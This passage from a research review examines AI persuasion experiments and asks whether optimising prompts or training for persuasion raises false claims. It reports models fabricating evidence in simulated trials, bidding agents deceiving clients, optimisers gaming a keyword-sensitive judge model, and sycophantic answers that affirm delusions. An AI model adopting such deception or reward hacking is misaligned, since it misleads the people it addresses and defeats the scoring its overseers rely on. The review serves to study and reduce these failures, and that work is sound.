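*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from later experiments. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants were also bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

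A false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one. If an optimiser selects a prompt because it produces more claims, that prompt will also produce more false ones. Experiments that automatically optimise prompts for persuasion can test this more directly.

Some methods avoided the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. Training the Llama models on persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points without making them less persuasive.

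### The same prompt on newer models

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the exact wording of the information prompt on models from 2025. They ran two experiments, in August and November of that year, with 19,145 participants in total. The chatbots argued about two American policies, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. Half of the chatbots had the information prompt and half had a plain instruction to persuade.

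The table gives the increase in the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. The size of these increases cannot be compared with that of shifts on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *August* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
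| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| *November* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

In November, GPT-5 had the largest effect with the plain prompt and almost the smallest with the information prompt. This is surprising because the information prompt had worked particularly well with OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

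Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive. The evidence for the drop in GPT is much stronger. Each August figure has a standard error of just over one point, so the gains of 0.7 and 0.8 points could easily be chance, but GPT-4.1's fall of 4.4 points is hard to explain that way. The November figures are less precise, with standard errors between 2.3 and 5.4 points, partly because the effects differed between policies and between arguments for and against them. But GPT-5 also showed a large fall.

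To look for an explanation, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten tactics. GPT-5 with the plain prompt stood out for urging people to act, for instance by contacting their state representative. People also changed their opinions more in conversations with more urging, while citing sources and numbers made no apparent difference. The change of opinion could instead have led to the urging, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest calling a politician when the person already seems to agree.

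A prompt that works on one model may backfire on another. Agrawal and colleagues had a better result when they moved GEPA's prompts from one model to another, as the prompts lost some of their benefit but still helped. Their tasks mostly had right answers, while persuasion may depend more on how a model tends to converse.

Because prompts transfer poorly between models, an automatic search may have an advantage: it can test prompts on whichever model the user has. Neither team tested this, but the table allows a rough estimate. In November, the four models averaged 16.0 points with the plain prompt and 14.7 with the information prompt. If each company's new model had been given the prompt that worked better on its old one in August, the average would have been 17.0, one point higher than with the plain prompt throughout. With data this noisy, that difference could easily be luck. However,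 a real search would compare many more than two prompts and wouldn't have to rely on results from an older model.

Such a search would need a lot of conversations. In the third British study, about 2,200 conversations per prompt gave a standard error of 0.47 points for the comparison with the basic prompt. By the same calculation, a gain of 2.29 points would equal two standard errors after about 375 conversations per prompt, so testing 20 prompts would take about 7,500 conversations. A company with a busy chatbot already has that many, but a small campaign would have to pay for them or rely on a simulated audience.

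The models' safeguards rarely prevented this kind of persuasion. The chatbots agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation in August and in all but one in November, when Claude discussed both sides instead. But these were ordinary positions in American politics and the prompts did not ask for anything false, so the results are only weak evidence of how the models would respond to a request for disinformation.

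### Comparisons with human persuaders

How much a better prompt matters also depends on who would otherwise write the messages. If models are no more persuasive than people, a campaign that already has good writers gains mainly speed and lower costs.

Evidence up to early 2025 showed no clear difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied considerably more across comparisons than chance would explain, so models may be more persuasive in some cases and people in others. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single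 written message instead of a conversation.

More recent results favour the models. In the August experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points on average, while a 30-to-60-second campaign video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots had the advantage of a much longer exchange, with a median of seven turns.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made a tougher comparison, in which people and models both persuaded by text conversation. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, the best performers from a three-week persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Further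 coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. Without the limit, the models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half. The limit reduced a model's factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. This fits the earlier finding about information and helps to explain the meta-analysis, since a model has little opportunity to use its speed in a short written message. The same would apply to slogans and social media posts, where the main attraction of a model is probably that it can produce a great many of them.

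For political topics, the researchers gave the models the information strategy from the 2025 study, so they can't say whether another prompt would have made GPT-5.4 more persuasive. GPT-5's earlier results make that a real possibility.

The last experiment, on donations to Save the Children, used a different prompt. It told Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, an approach that earlier research had found effective. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. The experiment did not include Claude with a plain prompt, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the wording.

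### Why real campaigns would achieve less

In these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation and measured their opinions immediately afterwards. Conditions outside a survey are less favourable to persuasion in at least three ways.

Attention is the most important factor. Participants in the British studies could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, yet they averaged seven, so they evidently found the conversations interesting. But they had already agreed to take part in a survey, and it is much harder to get a stranger to spend nine minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot. Suppose a campaign invites many people to chat and 2% accept. The information prompt would shift opinion by an average of 0.21 points across everyone invited (2% of 10.60), and the basic prompt by 0.17. If the campaign kept the basic prompt but got 3% to accept, the average shift would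 be 0.25. A campaign might therefore gain more by optimising the invitation than the argument.

The effects also fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change. The advantage of conversation over a written message faded even faster. In the one study that followed up both, the effect of a conversation fell from 8.8 to 3.2 points and that of a 200-word message from 6.1 to 3.0, so the gap shrank from 2.7 points to 0.2. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. An effect that lasts this long is some evidence that participants had not simply been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

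Finally, real campaigns face opposition. Participants heard one side of an argument, with nobody to correct a false statistic. They may also have thought little about many of the topics, whereas voters in a presidential election have usually heard a great deal already. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which likely Trump voters talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris. They moved 3.9 points towards Harris, well under half the shift that the information prompt achieved on policy questions in Britain.

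These problems may affect the percentage gain from a prompt less than the gain in points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited their participants online and the sample was not representative, although weighting the results to match the British census made little difference. They cite earlier research suggesting that the relative strength of different messages carries over from such samples even when the absolute effects do not. If so, on the models they tested, the information prompt could still be about 27% more persuasive than the basic one in a real campaign, but with a much smaller gain in points.

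The experiments could understate the risk because they measured the effect of a single conversation, while some people talk to a chatbot every day.

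## Does optimising for persuasion produce more falsehood?

It often does, but not always, and the largest effects come from experiments that retrained models instead of searching for prompts. Simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect it. Suppose an optimiser has to choose between three prompts for writing advertisements. It has a persuasion score for each, from 0 to 1, and somebody has counted the false claims in the resulting texts. (The numbers are illustrative.)

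| Prompt | Persuasion score | False claims per text | Score minus 0.1 per false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

If only persuasion counts, the optimiser keeps B, whose texts contain eight times as many false claims as those from A or C. Subtracting 0.1 for each false claim puts C first and B last. Choosing C instead of B lowers persuasion by 0.02 and avoids seven eighths of the false claims. Any penalty above about 0.03 per claim would be enough to put C ahead of B, because they differ by 0.02 in persuasion and 0.7 in false claims (0.02 / 0.7 ≈ 0.03).

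B might be persuasive because it produces more claims, both true and false, like the hand-written information prompt, rather than because some of its claims are false. If the most persuasive prompt were also the most accurate, the same optimiser would reduce falsehood. Selection increases falsehood only when higher-scoring prompts tend to be less truthful. Experiments are needed to test whether they are, and the results could differ between models, tasks and audiences.

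### Experiments that changed only the prompt

Reedi and colleagues ran the most direct test, DebateQD, which searches over debating instructions. They began with 35 short prompts, five in each of seven families. Six families were rational argument, social proof, authority, likeability, emotional appeal and deception. The seventh, a control, used deliberately inept persuasion. In each of 20 generations, the prompts competed in a tournament. The program then dropped the lower-rated half of each family (or the higher-rated half of the inept one), and a language model wrote replacements modelled on the survivors.

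The ratings work as they do in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. In every match, each prompt argued for both the right and the wrong answer, and spoke both first and second, so it couldn't raise its rating by getting the easier side.

The run in which deception overtook rational argument in the last two generations used the smallest of three models and 100 questions. Until then, the rational family had led for most of the search, passing 750 points by generation 16. Someone who took a prompt from the leading family would have ended up with rational argument after 15 generations but deception after all 20.

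That is weak evidence of a trend, because it comes from one run and the lead might have changed again in generation 21. The design also kept deceptive prompts in the population, because the families competed for ratings but not for places. An ordinary optimiser might have discarded every deceptive prompt while the rational ones were ahead.

The wording of the deceptive prompts changed during optimisation. In one example of five prompts from the family, the one that most plainly called for fabrication had the lowest initial rating, 332 against at least 460 for the other four. By generation 20, the opening lines of all five told the debater to pose as a leading authority and to stress how widely others agreed. A language model has no career, so it would have to invent one, but the prompts no longer explicitly called for invention. A person checking them might well find them pompous and miss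 that they were dishonest.

The link between more persuasive prompts and more accurate judges comes from a separate run with ten questions, where the correlation was 0.89. To measure accuracy, the researchers had two copies of the same prompt debate each other, one arguing for each answer, and counted how often the judge picked the right one. Part of the correlation probably comes from including the inept family, whose prompts were bad by design.

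The judges were language models too, from the same Qwen2.5 family as the debaters and the model that wrote the new prompts. These models may all favour kinds of argument that people don't. Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only score, since doing so can encourage deception.

A second experiment with fixed weights is closer to commerce. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of what it could deliver. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bids, and the auditor, who compared the bids with the profiles. After a session, the bidding model reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions once.

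The table gives averages across the six models when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Measure | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 5.7% | 36.7% |
| Sessions with at least one deceptive claim | 88.3% | 93.7% |
| Turns with deceptive content | 48.3% | 63.3% |
| Deceptive claims per session | 3.33 | 3.67 |

Every model moved in the same direction on all four measures. For example, GPT-5's share of bids won rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns with deceptive content rose from 64% to 78%.

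Ying and colleagues conclude that competition drives models towards deception, but their results support a weaker claim. The bidding models were already deceiving the client in 88% of sessions before they rewrote anything. After rewriting, they won more than six times as often but made only 10% more deceptive claims, so the extra lies can't explain much of the improvement. The lies may have become more convincing, or the models may have learned to answer the client's request more directly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

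The experiment also covers only part of a prompt search. It includes the step in which an optimiser proposes a new prompt, but the models never tried several prompts and kept the best, and the arithmetic above depends on that selection.

Some of the models had guidance to put honesty first when they rewrote their instructions. With this guidance, Gemini won every bid, with deceptive content in about 40% of turns. However, the number of deceptive claims rose to between 5.3 and 5.4 per session for Gemini and Kimi K2, compared with about 3.7 for models without the guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as more intense rhetoric, but they define it as the number of distinct deceptive claims. Either the models made more false claims in fewer turns, or GPT-4o's counts measured something else.

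They also argue that deception transfers better to new situations. In nine scenarios not used in the rewriting, Qwen3-Max won 67% of bids with instructions it had written under guidance to be honest and 100% with those written under guidance to deceive. The difference is three scenarios, too few to show whether they are right.

### Experiments that retrained the model

El and Zou chose which texts to train on in much the same way as an optimiser chooses prompts. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign speeches or social media posts from real sources, such as Amazon product descriptions, congressional candidates' biographies and news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty readers, who picked the text they preferred from each pair, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the readers'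 comments.

GPT-4o then checked about 1,000 new texts per task. The table gives the percentage it flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

| Problem | Model | Before | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57%) | 1.27 (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+6%) | 2.60 (+14%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22%) | 7.23 (+27%) |
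| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26%) | 6.41 (+26%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139%) | 4.79 (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−15%) | 5.53 (−29%) |

The relative changes sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation was from about nine sales pitches to about 15, out of 1,024. The increase in its social media posts is harder to dismiss, since the number with a problem rose from about 17 to 49. Llama's posts improved under both kinds of training. Presumably the simulated readers did not favour those with invented numbers, or the training would have made such posts more common.

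The paper's summary pairs some of these figures misleadingly, which makes success and deception look more closely linked than they were. It puts a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both numbers are Llama's, but they come from different kinds of training. The version that gained 6.3 points in sales raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the version that raised it by 14% gained 5.9 points in sales. For elections, the summary combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Qwen's sales rose by only 0.1 and 0.5 points, although its misrepresentation rose more in relative terms than Llama's did.

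The term "disinformation" also overstates what El and Zou measured. For elections and social media, GPT-4o flagged any number or quantity that did not appear in the source, so it would flag a correct figure from elsewhere but miss a false claim without a number. The measure captures one kind of fabrication and does not test for falsehood or intent. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the retrained model's post gave the number as 80, which is a serious error in a news report but not a lie. The researchers labelled 20 texts by hand for each of the three problems in the table and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 each time, so it seems to have applied its narrow test fairly well.

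To find out whether simulated customers resemble real ones, El and Zou asked 38 people to compare pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one written by the original Llama and one by the retrained version. People chose the retrained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, which is close to its gain with the simulated customers. Training on a simulated audience can therefore produce text that real people prefer. But the participants said only which description would make them more likely to buy. This did not test whether either description was true, so the result does not show whether false claims helped.

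The choice of simulated audience made a large difference. The readers in the main experiment had short biographies, and both examples in the paper are film characters, one of them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Sales rose by more than in the main experiment, and misrepresentation again increased in all four cases, by 18% on average. But the average change in election disinformation was zero, and the rate of disinformation on social media fell in three cases out of four. The most consistent result across both audiences was that misrepresentation in sales increased in all eight comparisons, although it never exceeded 3.6% of pitches.

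Wei and colleagues found a much larger effect in their simulated London trials. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. In some games the juror model began undecided. In others it was stubborn and started with a 0.10 probability of guilt, so a prosecutor could shift its belief by at most 0.90. Over 100 steps of reinforcement learning against the stubborn juror, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six.

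Some of the fabrications were absurd. The trials took place between 1674 and 1913, but in a case about a stolen bag of clothes, the text the smaller model generated for the juror mentioned surveillance video from a pub.

The juror had reason to accept this because it had been told that the prosecutor might withhold some evidence, but that any evidence it revealed was always true. This setup was close to ideal for fabrication. The prosecutor's instructions included a line about being honest, but this evidently had little effect when the prosecutor was rewarded for changing the juror's mind. Real customers know that advertisers exaggerate, so they should be harder to fool, although participants in the political experiments were bad at noticing when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

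By the end of training, nearly every game with the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% of games with the undecided one. The prosecutor may resort to fabrication when its list of evidence is not enough to convince a more sceptical juror. An advertiser with a mediocre product and wary customers is in a similar position.

The models also fabricated more on tasks they had never trained on. When trying to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to change their diet, the larger model produced more than twice as many fabrications as it had before the courtroom training.

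Differences between the experiments may explain why the two teams got such different results. Wei and colleagues rewarded the model repeatedly over 100 steps, while El and Zou made a single training pass over the winning texts. The courtroom game has three speeches of about 500 words each, which leaves far more room for invention than a one-paragraph sales pitch. El and Zou's customers were also not told to believe everything they read. Businesses that optimise their advertising will therefore not necessarily produce a sixfold increase in false claims.

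### Making falsehood costly

Wei and colleagues then tried to reduce the dishonesty without making the prosecutor less persuasive. They listed 11 misaligned strategies. Some were distortive, such as fabrication and misrepresentation, and others were coercive, such as threats or dictating what the juror should believe. The table shows how much each remedy reduced the number of these strategies the prosecutor used per game.

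| Remedy | When measured | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the prompt | Before persuasion training | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean demonstrations | Before persuasion training | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4 mini's clean demonstrations | Before persuasion training | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Guidance and a penalty | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
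| Guidance, GPT-5.4 mini's demonstrations and a penalty | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |
| Practice at detecting fabrications | After 100 steps | Almost none | Almost none |

The guidance was a hand-written addition to the prompt that defined 31 permitted strategies and the 11 forbidden ones. It is the only remedy in the table that did not change the models' weights, and it had a modest effect. The demonstrations were 614 transcripts with no forbidden strategies, and the researchers trained the models to imitate them.

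Neither remedy lasted once training for persuasion began. As long as the reward depended on the juror's belief, the models soon went back to the forbidden strategies. In some cases, a model's written reasoning correctly identified the strategies the prompt prohibited, but its speech to the juror still used them.

The penalty lasted better because it changed the reward itself. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy that a judge model found in a game. Since the stubborn juror's belief could shift by at most 0.90, three forbidden strategies cancelled out the largest possible gain.

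Persuasion improved much less with guidance and the penalty. Over the course of training, the shift in the juror's belief grew by 27% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger one, compared with about 76% and 132% when only persuasion counted, although those runs started from a different prompt. Adding GPT-5.4 mini's demonstrations recovered some of the loss, with growth of 31% and 48.5%. The penalty makes honest persuasion worthwhile, but the model still has to find honest arguments that work, and good examples seem to help with that.

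The results for falsehood are weaker than the table suggests. Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, and distortive ones proved harder to remove. The form of the penalty may partly explain this. It was a flat 0.3 for any game that contained a fabrication, so further fabrications in the same game did not increase it. Penalising each false claim, as in the example with prompts A, B and C, would fix that problem.

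After practice on examples from the trials, the models could identify unsupported claims nearly perfectly, but they used as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty reduced misaligned strategies without significantly improving detection. This suggests that better models would not solve the problem simply by making fewer mistakes. Some of the prosecutors' fabrications were mistakes, but fabrication was still rewarded after the models learned to recognise it.

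Every penalty also depends on an accurate count of false claims. In the courtroom experiment, the same Qwen model played the juror, applied the penalty and measured the results, so a prosecutor that learned to make false claims the model missed would have been scored as honest. Doctoral students reviewed the model's verdicts on 30 games, including some from penalised prosecutors, and agreed with 95% of them. That is reassuring, although the students were checking the model's answers rather than producing their own, which tends to increase agreement.

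A prompt optimiser has already exploited a weakness in a judge model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that had to find defects and explain them, with a judge model grading the explanations. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser produced a prompt that opened every explanation with a standard passage full of them. Wahi (2026) reports in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

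Testing the judge beforehand doesn't fully solve this. The same team tuned a judge on 15 directories of examples until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but its agreement fell to 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

If the judge misses enough false claims, prompt B scores highest again. Suppose it catches only a quarter of the false claims from each prompt. B's penalty shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02 and C's from 0.01 to 0.0025, which leaves B at 0.64 and C at 0.6375. A long search could make this worse because, among the prompts that produce false claims, it would tend to keep those whose false claims the judge misses. A judge model that checks each claim against a specification sheet should be harder to fool than one that rates how honest a text sounds, but political claims rarely come with such a sheet.

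The examples used in the search also matter. In one version of their search, Reedi and colleagues rewarded pairs of debating prompts for helping the judge reach the right answer. When the search used only three questions, the smallest model's prompts scored 11.7 percentage points lower on new questions than on those three. A business that checks honesty on a handful of products could end up with a prompt that is honest mainly about those products.

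Instead of penalising false claims, an advertiser could reject any prompt that averages more than, say, 0.2 of them per text. The advertiser then doesn't have to decide how much extra persuasion would justify a false claim, and prompt B is rejected however much it increases sales. Neither approach eliminates false claims. Prompt C passes both tests, but 10,000 advertisements written with it would still contain about 1,000.

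### What carries over from retraining to prompt search?

A penalty for falsehood carries over easily from retraining to prompt optimisation, because it changes the score, which any search method can use. It is less clear that the increase in falsehood carries over too, since retraining can change a model in ways that a prompt cannot.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, compared the GEPA prompt optimiser with reinforcement learning, using the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the same deliberately flawed scores for both. In one task, users asked whether a delusional belief was true, and the score rewarded agreeing with users who trusted AI but giving sensible answers to sceptical ones. In the paper's example, a user suspects that new streetlights are spying on them, and the bad answer praises the user's intuition and cites a study to support it.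 In another task, the model had to solve a word puzzle and point out any flaws in its solution. A judge model marked down solutions with visible flaws, so the model being tested could score higher by not mentioning them. A company writing about its own product has a similar incentive to leave out flaws.

Prompt search also produced prompts that exploited these scores. As the score rose, the quality the researchers cared about generally fell. GEPA usually gained less than reinforcement learning, and in two of the three tasks no prompt fully matched the retrained model's score. But reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many model calls.

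Prompt search also left better evidence of exploiting than retraining did. Prompts that led to frequent exploiting usually described the strategy in plain language, whereas the retrained models often exploited the score without mentioning it in their written reasoning. When the researchers had a language model delete the lines describing the strategy, exploiting decreased and true quality improved. However, they told that model which exploit to look for, which a company checking its own prompts may not know.

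In most of the runs, the researchers had also explicitly asked the optimiser model to look for exploits, because the models seemed reluctant to suggest any. That limits what we can learn from the experiment about a business that never asks for anything dishonest. The reluctance also points to a difference between the methods. Reinforcement learning adjusts weights by arithmetic, with no step that could reject a strategy for being dishonest, whereas a prompt optimiser relies on a language model to write the instructions, and that model may avoid writing dishonest ones.

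Fabrication may get past both this reluctance and a reading of the prompt, because a prompt can cause behaviour it does not ask for. Biddulph and Carroll point out that a prompt may not mention bad behaviour that the target model already shows without prompting. In an early version of the word puzzle, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt said, so the optimiser had no need to discourage self-criticism. Fabrication may often need no prompting either. The models in the bidding experiment deceived the client in most sessions before they had revised their instructions at all.

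Wahi uses a toy calculation to show why a model's existing habits matter. It has five possible outputs, some more common than others, and a score that overrates some of them. The average true quality starts at 0.31. When the score overrates two rare outputs, a method that can shift probability freely, as retraining roughly can, first raises true quality to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as it favours the overrated outputs. A more restricted method, which stands in for prompting, ends at 0.60. But when the score overrates the most common output, the restricted method lowers true quality to 0.04 while the score rises to 0.87.

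Although real prompts don't follow the formula in this calculation and Wahi ran no new experiments on language models, the reasoning is sound. A prompt's limited reach offers some protection against behaviour that is rare in a model, but little against behaviour that is already common. El and Zou's models misrepresented about 1% or 2% of products before training, so a prompt search might struggle to find much misrepresentation to select. It would find plenty in a model that makes misleading claims in most of its sales conversations.

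As Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutor models, the models became worse at recognising their own fabrications. Prompt search can't permanently reduce that ability because it doesn't change the model's weights. It could still select a prompt that suppresses the ability, since the same prosecutors missed more fabrications when questioned during a trial than outside it.

In the courtroom experiment, the guidance was a list of forbidden strategies that stayed in the prompt while training changed the model's weights. In a prompt search, the optimiser model rewrites the prompt, including the guidance, so it may remove a sentence about honesty if that sentence lowers the persuasion score. Keeping the sentence fixed would prevent this, but the optimiser could still add instructions that work against it.

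None of these teams ran the most important experiment, which is to search for prompts using persuasion scores from real people and then count the false claims in the results. Nor did any of them test how much adding a penalty for falsehood to a prompt search for persuasion would reduce persuasion. The evidence from retraining suggests that false claims would probably increase in many cases, though by less than in the courtroom, and that a penalty would remove some of them.

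Counting false claims would be easier than measuring persuasiveness. If false claims occur independently, about 120 texts per prompt are enough to distinguish a rate of 0.1 per text from 0.2, using a threshold of two standard errors. Measuring how persuasive each prompt is would take hundreds of people.

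## When does an optimised advertisement become deceptive marketing?

An advertisement can count as deceptive marketing even if nobody meant to mislead. A business can therefore break American or European law by publishing a false claim it never asked its optimiser to make. Businesses still have a good reason to optimise, because an advertisement that scores higher can bring in more clicks and more money.

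### Does optimisation pay?

The largest field trial comes from Meta. Facebook offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations on their text, and each advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, started with a model that had learned to imitate good advertisements. They trained a second model on pairs of old advertisements that differed only in their text, to predict which version drew more clicks. They then adjusted the writing model's weights to raise the predicted score. This is post-training rather than prompt optimisation, but a prompt optimiser could use the same score.

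For ten weeks from February 2024, the researchers randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the click-trained model or the imitation model. Click-through, the share of views that lead to a click, was 6.7% higher with the click-trained model, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. The trial compared only these two models, so it can't show whether either would beat a good copywriter.

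*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba tested model-written product titles against human ones on a large shopping platform, then retrained a small Qwen model on the titles that won more clicks. Many products had few views, so a title could easily win by luck. To account for this, the researchers ran the same test on two groups of customers. A title that won in only one group counted half as much in training as a title that won in both.

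In a two-week test on a million new products, the retrained model's titles had 4.76% higher click-through than human-written titles. When Alibaba used the system for all the platform's traffic, the gain was 1.11%, and revenue per thousand views rose by 1.02%. The same Qwen model with a simple prompt and no retraining did 9.83% worse than the human-written titles. A prompt optimiser would have had to close that gap before it earned the company anything, though the gap might have been smaller with a larger model.

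Amazon got better results from prompts alone, though against a weaker baseline. In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025) wrote two prompts by hand, with suggestions from marketing managers, and gave Claude Haiku details of the relevant products. The model's search advertisements had up to 9% higher click-through than templates that inserted the customer's search term into a stock phrase.

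None of these trials searched over prompts. Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *TextBO*, did search over prompts for advertising images, but they used a simulated audience instead of real customers. They invented eight campaigns, for products including a plant-based burger and a Swiss watch, and had Google's Imagen 4 turn each prompt into an advertisement. To simulate the audience, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the answers that each of 200 people had given to a 500-question survey, and had it rate from 1 to 5 how effective the advertisement would be for that person.

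TextBO uses many model calls to reduce the number of ratings it needs from the audience. Gemini suggests five edits to a prompt, Imagen makes an advertisement from each edited prompt, and Gemini picks the most promising in a knockout tournament. After five of these steps, the audience rates only the final winner, one of the 25 advertisements Imagen made. Gemini also compares the best and worst advertisements so far and writes general lessons for later edits, such as showing people eating together.

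Kang and Yoganarasimhan prove that, under simplifying assumptions, picking the best of N edits approximates a standard search rule. The rule ranks each option by μ + βσ, where μ is its expected quality, σ is the uncertainty about that quality, and β is proportional to √(ln N). Trying more edits at each step therefore makes the search more likely to choose unfamiliar ideas, whose quality is less certain.

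Starting from the five weakest of 64 prompts, TextBO raised the average rating by 0.39 points in ten rounds. A version of GEPA adapted to the same task raised it by 0.32. By the third round, both had overtaken the best of the original 64. However, Gemini suggested the edits, chose between the advertisements and simulated the audience, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's own biases. Kang and Yoganarasimhan acknowledge that simulated preferences may differ from those of real people.

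In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 Americans two advertisements for a phone called the Xphone, one made by people and the other by AI. Language models wrote the AI text, one of the researchers picked the best version, and an image generator supplied the picture. Nobody optimised the prompts. Overall, 59.1% of participants preferred the AI advertisement.

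| Type of appeal | Preferred the AI advertisement |
|---|---|
| Authority (expert endorsement) | 63.0% |
| Consensus (popularity with other users) | 62.5% |
| Cognition (product features) | 59.5% |
| Scarcity (limited availability) | 51.5% |

Participants then guessed which advertisement was AI-generated. Of the 333 who guessed wrongly, 71.5% had preferred the AI advertisement. Of the 467 who guessed correctly, 235 (50.3%) had preferred the AI advertisement and 232 (49.7%) the human one. Meguellati and colleagues conclude that AI advertisements still win after detection, but they compare the 50.3% with the 40.9% that human advertisements scored among all participants. Compared with the 49.7% from the same group, AI had no meaningful lead.

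Participants chose an advertisement before guessing which was human-made, so some may have assumed that the one they liked was the human one. The link between their choices and guesses therefore doesn't show that recognising AI puts people off, either.

### What does a click score reward?

Advertisers would rather optimise for sales than clicks, but sales are too rare to measure easily, so Jiang and colleagues used clicks. Detecting a rise in click-through from 3.1% to 3.3% takes about 62,000 views of each version, using two standard errors as the threshold. If one in 50 people who click goes on to buy, detecting the same relative rise in sales takes about 3.2 million views of each. Customers also click before they have read the specifications or used the product, when a false claim is hardest to notice.

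An invented feature can raise this score because the customer discovers the truth only later. An invented discount, such as the unauthorised "up to 50% off" in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*'s demonstration, would work the same way. In *Moloch's Bargain*, training on simulated customers' choices increased misrepresentation in sales pitches.

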